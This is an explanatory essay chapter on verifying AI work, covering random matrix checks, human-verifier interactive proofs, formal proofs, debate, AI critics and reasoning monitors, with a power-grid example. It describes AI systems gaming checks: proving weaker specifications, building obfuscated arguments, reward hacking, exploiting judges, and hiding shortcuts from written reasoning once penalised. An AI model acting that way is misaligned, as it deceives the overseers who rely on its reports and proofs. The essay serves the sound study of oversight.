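A matrix is a table of numbers, and engineers use large ones to work out how current flows through a power grid. To get the entry in a given row and column of the product of two matrices, A and B, they multiply each number in that row of A by the corresponding number in that column of B and add up the results. If both matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, computing the whole product this way takes a billion multiplications.

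Suppose an AI system supplies a table C and claims that it is the product. Repeating all the work would settle the matter, but Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test in 1977:

1. Toss a coin for each column to get a random list r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Compare the two answers. If they differ, C is not the product.

The test never multiplies one table by another, so it takes about three million small multiplications instead of a billion.

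The check is easy to follow by hand on small tables. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The true product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20). Suppose the AI system's C has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 21), so its last number is too high by one. Two of the four possible lists r expose the error.

| r | B × r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
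| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (0, 5) | (10, 20) | (10, 21) | Exposed |
| (1, 1) | (2, 6) | (14, 30) | (14, 31) | Exposed |

At least half of the lists expose any wrong product, whatever its size. If a column of C contains an error, the lists can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in that column's position. Changing that position from 0 to 1 adds the wrong column to one answer and the correct column to the other. This changes the gap between the two answers in the row with the error, so the gap cannot be zero for both lists, and at least one list in each pair exposes the error.

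A wrong product therefore has at most a 1/2 chance of passing one test and at most a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of passing five separate tests. After 20 tests, the maximum chance is about one in a million. A correct product always passes. Fourteen tests would meet the standard calculated earlier for the grid's reviewers, which allowed them to approve at most one in 11,000 disastrous plans.

The reviewer must choose r after the AI system has committed to C. If the system knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column. If it doesn't know r, it gains nothing by searching for a wrong product that is especially likely to pass, because no wrong product has a better than even chance of passing any one test. This is a large advantage over human judgement, which a system can learn to predict. But a system that can keep submitting wrong products gets a new chance with each,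 so a reviewer who allows many attempts needs to run more tests of each one. With five tests per product, the chance that at least one of 22 wrong products passes could be about even.

Christiano and Wentworth could not settle whether plans are easier to check than to produce, but mathematicians now know that the product of two matrices (tables of numbers) is easier to check than to compute. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. So even with the best possible method, the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^2.25, while the work of one random test of a proposed answer grows as n².

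### A person as the verifier

Freivalds' test is closely related to interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover before accepting or rejecting its claim. In the standard theory, the verifier is a program that performs every check perfectly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes the verifier a person and allows for their mistakes.

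In their protocol, the claim stays fixed throughout. The AI system first gives its answer and an argument for it. In each round, the person chooses something to check, the system supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. If any check fails, the person refuses the claim and the review ends. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a level set in advance. If the rounds run out first, they refuse it. They can also ask the system to clarify something, which uses up a round but adds no evidence.

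The amount of evidence depends on two numbers. One is q, the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person performs correctly. The other is c, the lowest chance that the person does perform it correctly. Zhang and colleagues assume the worst about mistakes, namely that every slip lets a false claim through. The chance that a false claim passes a round is then at most:

p = 1 − c × (1 − q)

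The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/p. To keep the chance of false acceptance below 5%, the person accepts only when the evidence reaches 1/0.05, or 20. With Freivalds' test and no slips, p is 1/2, so the evidence doubles with each pass. It is 16 after four passes and 32 after five, so the person accepts after the fifth.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below the chosen level, whatever strategy the AI system uses and whenever the person decides to stop. When the claim is false, the evidence is multiplied by 1/p with a probability of at most p and otherwise falls to zero, so on average it doesn't grow. In the same way, a gambler who starts with $1 and never gets better than fair odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20.

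The second result concerns true claims and requires a cooperative system. If the system answers adequately with probability at least a in every round, and the person performs each check correctly with probability at least c, the person accepts a true claim after n checks with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ. A system that gives useless answers can therefore lead the person to reject its true claims, but it can't make the person accept a false claim more often than the limit allows.

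#### The cost of human slips

Someone who performs each check correctly 98% of the time completes five without error about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904). If the AI system also gives an adequate answer 99% of the time in each check, the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims falls to about 86%. Adding checks makes false acceptance rarer but gives the person more chances to wrongly reject a true claim. The table assumes Freivalds' test, a person who is right 98% of the time and a system that always answers adequately.

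| Checks required | Wrong product accepted, at most | Correct product accepted, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 92% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 67% |

If an organisation wants to accept at most 5% of wrong products and refuse at most 10% of correct ones, five is the only number of checks that guarantees both. Someone whose check fails could redo the arithmetic with the same list r before refusing the product. That would keep many correct products from being refused, but it would also give the person a second chance to accept a wrong one through an arithmetic mistake. A computer could also do the arithmetic, with hardly any such mistakes.

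Whether several small checks work better than one complete check depends on how hard people find each task. Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches for checking products of tables with 20 rows and 20 columns, giving the person the same total effort in each case. Multiplying the tables directly is an exact check, but they assume the person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so up to 6.2% of wrong products could be accepted. With five random tests, at most 3.3% could be. But when they halve the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication, it also meets both targets.

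Nobody has measured that yet. A slip rate of 2% may be realistic for careful arithmetic, but the testers who reviewed Claude Code's commands approved 86% of the clearly dangerous ones. A low average slip rate would not justify the guarantee either, because the limit on slips must hold in every round, even against a system that gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse the reviewer.

#### Simulations without people

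No human took part in the simulations that accompany the theory. One language model defended an answer, and another questioned it and decided whether to accept it. The questioner carried out no prescribed checks, so the theorems did not apply to it.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions. Its questioner, the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 6% of the wrong answers. Haiku accepted 9% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was smaller, a difference that could be chance. The same two models did much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, even though Sonnet was not told to deceive. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones, so its approval was, if anything, a sign that the answer was wrong, though this difference could also be chance. A stronger pair,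 GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted 37% of wrong answers and 73% of right ones on the same questions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to ask about the parts that mattered. A human reviewer who questions an AI system about relay settings could have the same problem. If nobody knows how likely the questions are to expose a false claim, even many satisfactory answers don't guarantee that the claim is true.

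Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by other researchers in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

### When random checks do not help

Random checks work badly when each one covers only a small part of the claim. Suppose a plan has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them. A reviewer who checks one requirement at random has a 5% chance of finding the problem, and the chance of still missing it after n random checks, with repeats allowed, is 0.95ⁿ. It takes 59 such checks to find the problem with 95% confidence, while checking each requirement once takes 20 and is certain to find it. Without repeats, random checking still takes 19 checks to reach 95%, only one fewer than checking every requirement.

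Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, the protocol needs 332 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a faulty schedule below 5%. An organiser with that error rate would almost certainly reject a good schedule long before reaching 332 checks.

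Freivalds' test does better because a random list combines about half of the columns in a single comparison, so one wrong number affects at least half of all possible tests. Checking one requirement drawn from a list gives no information about the others. Random draws are useful when flaws are common. If five of the 20 requirements were broken, 11 draws would be enough to find one with 95% confidence. But finding one bad setting among two thousand relays with the same confidence would take 5,990 draws. A program can compare all two thousand settings with their limits in less than a second, so there is no reason to sample them.

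The check also depends on the list of requirements being complete. In the conference example, the organiser writes down the requirements before questioning the AI system and compares its answers with the original records. If the system wrote the list, it could leave out a requirement that the schedule does not meet.

### Proofs that a machine checks

A formal proof can cover far more kinds of claim than Freivalds' test. The proof's author writes out every step in a precise language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The program can do this without any account of why the proof works or where it is heading, and the person who runs it doesn't need one either.

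Proof checking suits AI systems that make mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program whose code people have verified. Repeated attempts are harmless unless the checker contains a mistake, which a long enough search might find. An organisation that relies on such proofs for decisions that could be catastrophic could guard against this by running each proof through a second checker written by different people.

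#### A theorem whose proof its proposer had not understood

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was a prominent open problem about what quantum computers can do. It implies that they have no exponential advantage over classical computers on yes-or-no questions about random data, counting only how many times a computer has to read the data. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found a proof with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model, according to its paper *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). The system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof passed every check in Lean, a widely used proof assistant.

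Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. He still believed the proof was correct because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had already gone through it and understood it.

Expert review and Lean verification each cover a weakness of the other. Experts can overlook a gap in an argument, as they did for eleven years with Kempe's proof, and in 2019 Aaronson himself blogged about an attempted proof of this conjecture that turned out to be flawed. Lean rejects proofs with such gaps. But a Lean certificate shows only that the theorem as written in Lean is true, so someone still has to check that its definitions mean what mathematicians intended, which is much less work than following the proof.

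People can also misunderstand what a correct theorem means. Aaronson describes a computer scientist who responded to the theorem by telling 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". The theorem rules out one kind of quantum advantage that most experts already doubted. It does not affect Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring large numbers. A manager who read only that post would have misunderstood the result.

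#### Proofs about 123 software libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied machine-checked proofs to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of unusual inputs (fuzzing).

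Fuzzing can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since there are about 10²⁴ inputs of just ten bytes. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a project that automatically converted existing fuzzing tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the tested program crash. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One type, which also turned up in the libexpat library, lets certain inputs overflow the memory reserved for them.

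The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 25 years to read them all. Reviewers don't have to read them because the checker does, so in this case at least, the volume of an AI system's work does not overwhelm the people responsible for it.

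Claude's no-crash proofs for software libraries have a narrow scope. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 points at which tests enter the libraries, in a mathematical model of a particular type of processor and operating system. A library could still crash when another program uses a function that the tests never reach, or when the real machine differs from the model. It could also return wrong answers without crashing. OpenNET reports a stronger proof for one piece of software, in which Claude showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard for its format. This was possible because the standard already specified what the software should do.

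### Proving the right thing

A reviewer who relies on a formal proof has to trust that the proof is valid and that the proved property is the one people need. A proof checker can determine whether the proof is valid, but not whether the property is the right one, because people's needs are not part of the mathematics.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a company that sells help with this, but their argument is sound. A checked proof covers only its model of the system and its specification, which states exactly what the system should do.

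A specification can leave out a basic requirement. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, discusses a tool for checking system designs and gives the example of a rule that at most one traffic light may be green at a time. A junction where every light stays red forever satisfies this rule. The designer also has to require that each light eventually turns green, and perhaps limit how long drivers wait. These requirements get added only if somebody notices that they are missing.

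Another common mistake is an assumption that is never true. Suppose a proof shows that the relay settings prevent a blackout whenever the total load is above 9,000 megawatts and below 8,000. The proof is valid for any settings, because the situation it describes cannot occur. An engineer would notice this immediately in a specification of a few lines, but might miss it in one of fifty pages, where the two contradictory assumptions could be far apart.

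An AI system that writes both the specification and the proof can easily succeed by specifying something weaker than people wanted. If its training rewards proofs that pass the checker, it will tend towards statements that are easy to prove. The engineers should therefore write the specification themselves, or at least have people who understand it approve it before the system starts the proof. Any later change to the specification needs new approval.

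In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but notes that people use "formally verified" to mean very different things, and that systems described this way can still have bugs. A grid operator whose supplier uses the phrase should ask to see the exact property that was verified and the assumptions behind it.

### What the grid's engineers could prove

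The engineers can check many claims about the AI system's two thousand relay settings without knowing why it chose them. The figures in this table are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Claim | Can a program check it? | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every setting is within the range its manufacturer allows | Yes, by comparing two thousand numbers | Whether the relay in the field is the model in the records |
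| At every fault current from 500 to 8,000 amps, each relay acts at least 0.3 seconds before its backup | Yes, from the formulas for the relays' timing | Whether a worn breaker opens as fast as the formulas assume |
| No relay disconnects a line that is carrying its permitted load or less | Yes | Whether the permitted load is right |
| If any two lines fail, no healthy line disconnects | Yes, in a model of the grid | Whether the grid behaves like the model |
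| The settings will cause no disaster | No | Nearly everything the engineers are worried about |

For the timing claim, a proof can catch a flaw that simulations miss. Suppose one relay acts after 0.40 seconds at 2,000 amps and its backup after 0.75 seconds, a long enough gap of 0.35 seconds. At 6,000 amps both relays act faster, after 0.25 and 0.45 seconds, and the gap of 0.20 seconds is too short. If the engineers simulated faults only up to 5,000 amps, they might miss the problem. An attempted proof would have to cover every current in the range, so it would fail, and the program could report a current at which the gap is too short, which any engineer could confirm with a calculator.

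Claims about several failures at once take much more work to check. If the grid has 1,500 lines, there are about 1.1 million ways for two of them to fail and about 210 billion ways for four to fail. At a thousand simulations a second, the two-line cases would take less than 20 minutes and the four-line cases more than six years. Random sampling would not solve this, because if a single combination of four lines led to a blackout, a million random simulations would have about a 1 in 210,000 chance of including it. A proof can sometimes cover billions of cases at once, for example by showing that nothing that happens in one part of the grid can overload a line in another. Nobody can tell in advance whether such a proof exists for particular settings, but the engineers could ask the AI system for settings that come with one and reject those that do not, which is Christiano's suggestion with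 a much stricter standard.

#### Why nobody can prove that there will be no disaster

The claim that the settings will cause no disaster is too inexact to prove. The engineers would first have to define a disaster, such as more than 100,000 customers without power for more than a day, and say when the settings, rather than the storm, have caused it. Most of the difficulty would remain, because the claim covers everything that could happen to a real grid. A crew might wire a relay incorrectly, a neighbouring operator might change its settings without telling anyone, or ice might bring down more lines than anyone had thought possible. A proof can include any of these events once somebody has described it, but no program can confirm that every possible event has been described.

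The engineers can prove that a defined event does not occur in a given model under given assumptions. They need evidence from the grid to judge whether the model matches it. They can compare the model with records of past disturbances, and trial use on a few lines would provide further evidence. If the model is wrong about how lines behave in extreme cold, a valid proof could make things worse by leading people to drop other checks.

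Reviewers can check some useful claims without defining disaster. For example, the engineers could have a program check whether, in every modelled fault, the new settings leave no more customers without power than the old ones. If this is true for all but 40 faults, they can examine those 40 instead of two thousand settings. The comparison still misses faults outside the model, but nobody has to understand the settings as a whole to make it.

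Such proofs can lower the risk substantially without making it small. Suppose 1% of proposed settings are disastrous, 70% of those break a property on the engineers' list, and all good proposals satisfy every property. Machine-checked proofs would then cut the share of disastrous settings from 1% of all proposals to about 0.3% of those that pass. The 70% figure is uncertain because the engineers can estimate it only from failures they already know about. It may also fall over time if the AI system's developers train the system to satisfy the list.

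Before relying on the list, the engineers can at least test it on settings that contributed to past blackouts. If those settings satisfy every property on the list, it is missing at least one property.

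## Using AI critics and written reasoning to help the reviewer

Even with machine-checked proofs, the engineers have to judge whether their model of the grid is realistic and their list of properties is complete. Scalable oversight could help them by having other AI systems look for flaws in the settings, argue against them or explain them. The engineers still make the decision, so this helps only if they can tell a good argument from a bad one on a subject where the systems have more expertise than they do.

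### How a debate runs

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. It builds on the idea that people can often confirm a flaw once someone points it out, which Christiano later defended against Wentworth. On the grid, a debate might run like this:

1. The engineers ask whether the new settings could cause a blackout if two lines fail on a summer evening. One AI system has to argue that they could, and another that they could not.
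2. Both systems write an opening argument at the same time. The defender writes that the neighbouring lines always have enough spare capacity to carry the extra load.
3. Each system reads the other's argument and answers it. The critic replies that one line does not have the capacity, because the defender used a limit that applies only in cold weather, when the air cools the line.
4. The defender answers that the limit applies all year.
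5. An engineer looks up the line's summer limit and decides who is right.

The engineer has to check only one number instead of two thousand settings. Debate should favour the truth because a false conclusion usually needs other false claims to support it, and the critic has to expose only one of them. Suppose the defender's case has 1,024 steps and one is false. If the critic can keep identifying which half of the remaining steps contains the error, ten choices leave a single step for the engineer to check. This resembles an interactive proof, except that an expert opponent chooses what to check.

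A critic that invents a flaw can be caught in the same way. If developers train both systems to win, and honest arguments usually win, the systems should learn to argue honestly.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

The main objection to debate is that a critic may know a conclusion is false without being able to find the false step in the argument for it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Suppose the defender gives an argument of 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The defender may not know which one either. If the critic challenges a step at random, the engineer will almost certainly find it sound, and the defender will look more trustworthy.

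*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two theoretical replies. In one, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed a form of debate in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computing, and the dishonest side gains no advantage from using exponentially more. But the result assumes that the question breaks down into steps the honest side can work through, which may not hold for a judgement about a whole power grid.

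Their 2025 reply, prover-estimator debate, addresses obfuscated arguments. One system breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the error. If it gives each of 1,000 smaller claims a 99.9% chance of being true, and errors in different claims are independent, the chance that all are true is only 0.999^1000, or about 37%. That is a good reason to reject the argument, even though every smaller claim looks fine.

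But the estimates have to be extremely precise. If each step had a 99.999% chance of being right, the whole argument would have a 99% chance, and it is very hard to tell 99.9% from 99.999%. The guarantee therefore covers only arguments whose conclusions stay much the same when the estimates change slightly. Engineers who insisted on such arguments would reject some good settings because the only arguments for them were long and fragile. That is acceptable for the grid, which can keep its old settings.

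### What debate did for human judges

Theorems about debate assume that judges can reliably check the last disputed step. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested how well people judge actual debates. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. In one pair, about supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement was that US policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it only supported exploratory research. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to pick the false statement. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief of this kind.

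Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and they wrote simultaneously because earlier experiments suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. The study recruited 507 participants online and divided them among five arrangements. Participants chose a statement and gave their confidence before and after the debate. One arrangement replaced the debate with a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements, true or false, and answered the judge's questions.

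| Arrangement | Right before | Right at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

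Carro and colleagues calculated the last two rows by grouping judges who had already read debates and working out how each group would have voted. Only the plain debate and the two kinds of voting showed a statistically significant gain. Discussion added nothing to the gain from reading the debate. The single adviser made judges more confident but no more accurate, which is a warning for grid engineers who question only the AI system that proposed the settings.

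The headline gain, from 41.3% (38 of 92 judges correct) to 57.6% (53 of 92), is less impressive than it looks. These judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, while the other single-judge groups started at about 50%, so some of the improvement may be a return to the average. With so few judges, the true accuracy after debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. They finished nine percentage points ahead of the judges who heard a single adviser, but that difference could also be due to chance. Still, every group that read debates ended above 50%, so debate probably helped a little.

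#### A decision that must not go wrong

Suppose an engineer reads debates about whether plans are safe, and judges both safe and dangerous plans correctly 57.6% of the time. The engineer then approves 42.4% of the dangerous plans and 57.6% of the safe ones. By the earlier formula, approval multiplies the odds of disaster by 0.424 ÷ 0.576, or about 0.74. If 1% of proposed plans are disastrous, about 0.74% of approved plans are too. With an accuracy of 65.3%, the share would be about 0.53%. The discerning reviewers we assumed earlier reduced it to 0.22%, which was still far too high for a regional power grid.

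Acting only on confident judgements doesn't solve the problem. When judges who had read debates put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right only 75% of the time, and fewer than three in ten judgements were that confident.

More judges would help if their mistakes were independent. A majority vote of 401 such judges, each right 57.6% of the time, would be wrong only about once in a thousand decisions. But people who read the same transcript will tend to fall for the same misleading argument, so adding them gives much less protection than adding independent judges would.

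A modest gain in accuracy is more valuable in training, which debate was first proposed for, than in reviewing a single decision. Developers can train a model on thousands of slightly unreliable judgements, and many of the random errors will cancel out. An engineer who approves the relay settings makes only one judgement, so there are no others to average it with. There is some evidence that training by debate works. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which it reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted) compared with ordinary AI feedback. They also cite an experiment in which debate training improved answers to mathematical problems, but the debaters learned to exploit their judge.

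Grid engineers would have advantages over these participants, since they know their field and can check a disputed number in a simulator. But their task would also be harder, because a plan for two thousand relays involves a long chain of reasoning, while the statements in the experiment were short factual claims. The researchers wrote those claims themselves and did not have experts check them.

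### Weaker AI models as judges

People can't read a debate about each of 10,000 actions a day. An operator could instead have a smaller AI model judge the debates, one that it trusts more than the system it is supervising. Carro and colleagues also tested such judges, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

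These models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so debate had little to add. In some earlier experiments, debate helped because the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and their arguments brought out passages from it. The advantage shrinks when the judge can see everything. Similarly, the grid's engineers can already read every setting but need to understand what the settings do together.

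#### A critic that is free to agree

In an ordinary debate, one side has to argue for something false. Elasky and colleagues tested a version without this requirement. One AI system proposes a solution and argues for it. A second says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, whose answers a program can check.

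The critic helped in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, compared with letting the proposer argue alone. The judges gained 7 to 16 points on a score that weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally. They approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as they did without the critic. This is the most useful kind of improvement for decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic, because it reduces false acceptances without adding many false rejections.

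In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also checked the solution far less often once a critic was added, and treated its objection as an opinion to summarise. In the successful pairings, the judges tested the critic's objections, for example by checking an input on which it claimed the program would fail. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its objections.

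The critic's first statement provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The grid operator might therefore need only one good critique of each plan, which takes less compute and less time to read than a debate. Before relying on a critic, the operator can test whether it finds more planted flaws than the engineers do, since otherwise it would add little.

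#### Advisers that try to agree

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replace debate with collaboration. They worry that debate rewards persuasion, which a weak judge can't distinguish from truth. Two AI advisers that disagree look for the specific point on which their disagreement depends. After each of up to five turns, either adviser can keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then gives the final answer.

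The study used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two advisers had started with the right answer. The judges were right 19.6% of the time alone, 49.2% after a conventional debate and 62.1% when the advisers tried to resolve their disagreement. They were right 57.0% of the time when the advisers argued separately without reading each other's answers, which was better than after a debate.

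But the judge contributed very little to the 62.1%. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judge models accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, whether it was right or wrong. So the result mainly measures how often the advisers persuaded each other of the right answer. On the same questions, the stronger adviser in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on its own, so a judge who knew which adviser was stronger could have done slightly better by always accepting that adviser's own answer.

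Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest and call a false consensus an "agreement trap". For the relay settings, this trap could be worse than an open disagreement, because engineers have less reason to investigate a line's capacity when both advisers agree on the wrong figure. The engineers should at least read the advisers' separate first answers and ask why one of them changed its answer.

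#### As the systems grow stronger

Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four games in which a weaker AI model supervises a stronger one: debate, the bluffing game Mafia, a search for hidden malicious code, and a wargame. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but the success rate in every game fell as the supervised model grew stronger.

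A test of oversight can become out of date when the operator upgrades its AI system. Engineers who did well with a critic last year may do worse with a new system whose mistakes are subtler, even if they and the critic are as good as before. The critic can improve too, but the engineers who have to judge between the critic and the system will not improve nearly as fast. The operator should repeat the test after each major upgrade. Until the results are in, it should give the new system no more authority than the system would have without the critic.

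### Why a persuasive explanation is weak evidence

A simpler kind of help is to have the AI system explain its own recommendation. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues at Harvard Business School and elsewhere tested this with 228 people who screened 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. Some people worked alone, some saw whether GPT-4 would pass or reject each entry, and some saw both its recommendation and its written reasons.

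People working alone agreed with the AI 54% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw a bare recommendation and 75% for those who also saw reasons. The overall difference between the last two groups is small because it comes almost entirely from one kind of decision.

Some grounds for rejection were factual, such as that an entry had not reached the prototype stage. Written reasons did not increase agreement with the AI on these grounds. Others were matters of opinion, such as whether the entry was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. When the AI recommended rejecting an entry on such grounds, 24% of people working without the AI would have rejected it. The figure rose to 44% when people saw the AI's recommendation alone, and to about 56% when they also saw its reasons. Experts were as susceptible to the AI's influence as non-experts.

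The reasons thus had the most influence where they were hardest to check. Consistent with this, when the AI gave factual reasons for rejection, screeners who clicked around more in the entry were more likely to overrule it. However, the screeners had only about two and a half minutes per entry, and people with more time might question the reasons more.

More agreement with the AI would be good if its advice were better than people's own judgement. In a later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), both groups with AI help chose better than people working alone, but those given written reasons chose no better than those given only recommendations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer revision in which only the recommendations without reasons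 improved decisions. Wright reports that people who saw reasons were less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong, and rejected more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. The versions differ on whether AI advice with reasons is better than no AI advice, but none showed that adding reasons improved people's choices.

An explanation is evidence for a decision only if sound decisions are more likely to come with such an explanation than unsound ones. Suppose an AI system can write a convincing explanation for 95% of its sound relay plans and 95% of its dangerous ones. By the earlier formula, a convincing explanation multiplies the odds of danger by 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, so the engineers learn nothing from it. Language models can write fluently in favour of almost anything, so the real ratio may be close to one.

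The engineers can learn more from a claim they can test. Suppose the explanation predicts how the grid would respond to a particular fault, and the engineers simulate that fault separately. If such predictions are correct for 95% of sound plans and 30% of dangerous ones, a correct prediction multiplies the odds that the plan is dangerous by about 0.32. Most of the evidence comes from the test, and the explanation is useful because it shows the engineers what to test.

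Even a completely truthful explanation can mislead. In *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026), participants judged which of two possibilities was true and received details that were accurate but irrelevant to the choice. They should have ignored these details, but many revised their beliefs as if the two possibilities were equally likely. This happened most often when the details appeared as clues in a story and hardly ever when a message said that there was no new information. An engineer who strongly suspects that the settings are dangerous could become less suspicious after reading true but irrelevant facts about the grid.

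Explanations do have some benefits. DHInsights describes a study in which AI-written explanations didn't significantly improve physicians' accuracy but made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. That could help a hospital decide which cases need a second opinion. Stanford researchers found that people rely less on wrong advice when checking an explanation takes less effort or brings more reward, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* The grid operator could ask for explanations in the form of a few predictions that an engineer can test in minutes.

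### What written reasoning can reveal

A model may need to write out its reasoning to solve a difficult problem, so the reasoning can contain things that an explanation written afterwards would leave out, such as a plan to make a failing test pass without fixing the program. Reviewers, or another AI model working for them, can search the reasoning for such plans.

Training could make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. Before the penalty, the model takes 100 shortcuts in a set of test tasks and mentions 90 of them. Afterwards, it takes 80 and mentions 40, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts rises from 10 to 40.

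Someone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would think that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had fallen by only a fifth. Even a perfect reader of the reasoning, who would have missed one shortcut in ten before the penalty, would miss half of them afterwards. Such training favours reasoning that leaves the shortcuts out, so this can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

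An AI system that is penalised for writing about a plan to skip a safety test might skip the test without writing about it. Most managers who saw such a plan would want to train that thought away, but it is safer to leave the reasoning alone, stop the action, and look for whatever made skipping the test attractive. An organisation that buys an AI system can't control how the developer trained it, but it can ask whether any part of the training rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning.

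Reviewers can reduce the risk further by using written reasoning only as grounds for refusing an action. If the reasoning behind the relay settings shows that the system left a failed simulation out of its report, the engineers have a strong reason to refuse. If the reasoning contains nothing suspicious, they should check the settings as thoroughly as they would have without it. A system then can't make approval more likely by writing innocent-looking reasoning.

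### When the critic shares the fault

AI critics don't get tired, and the classifier that reviews Claude Code's commands stopped a far greater number of dangerous commands than human testers did. But an AI critic may have learned from the same data as the system it reviews, or be a copy of it. If both rely on the false assumption that a worn circuit breaker opens as quickly as a new one, the critic will not flag settings that depend on it. That would be a common-cause failure, and adding more copies of the critic would not prevent it.

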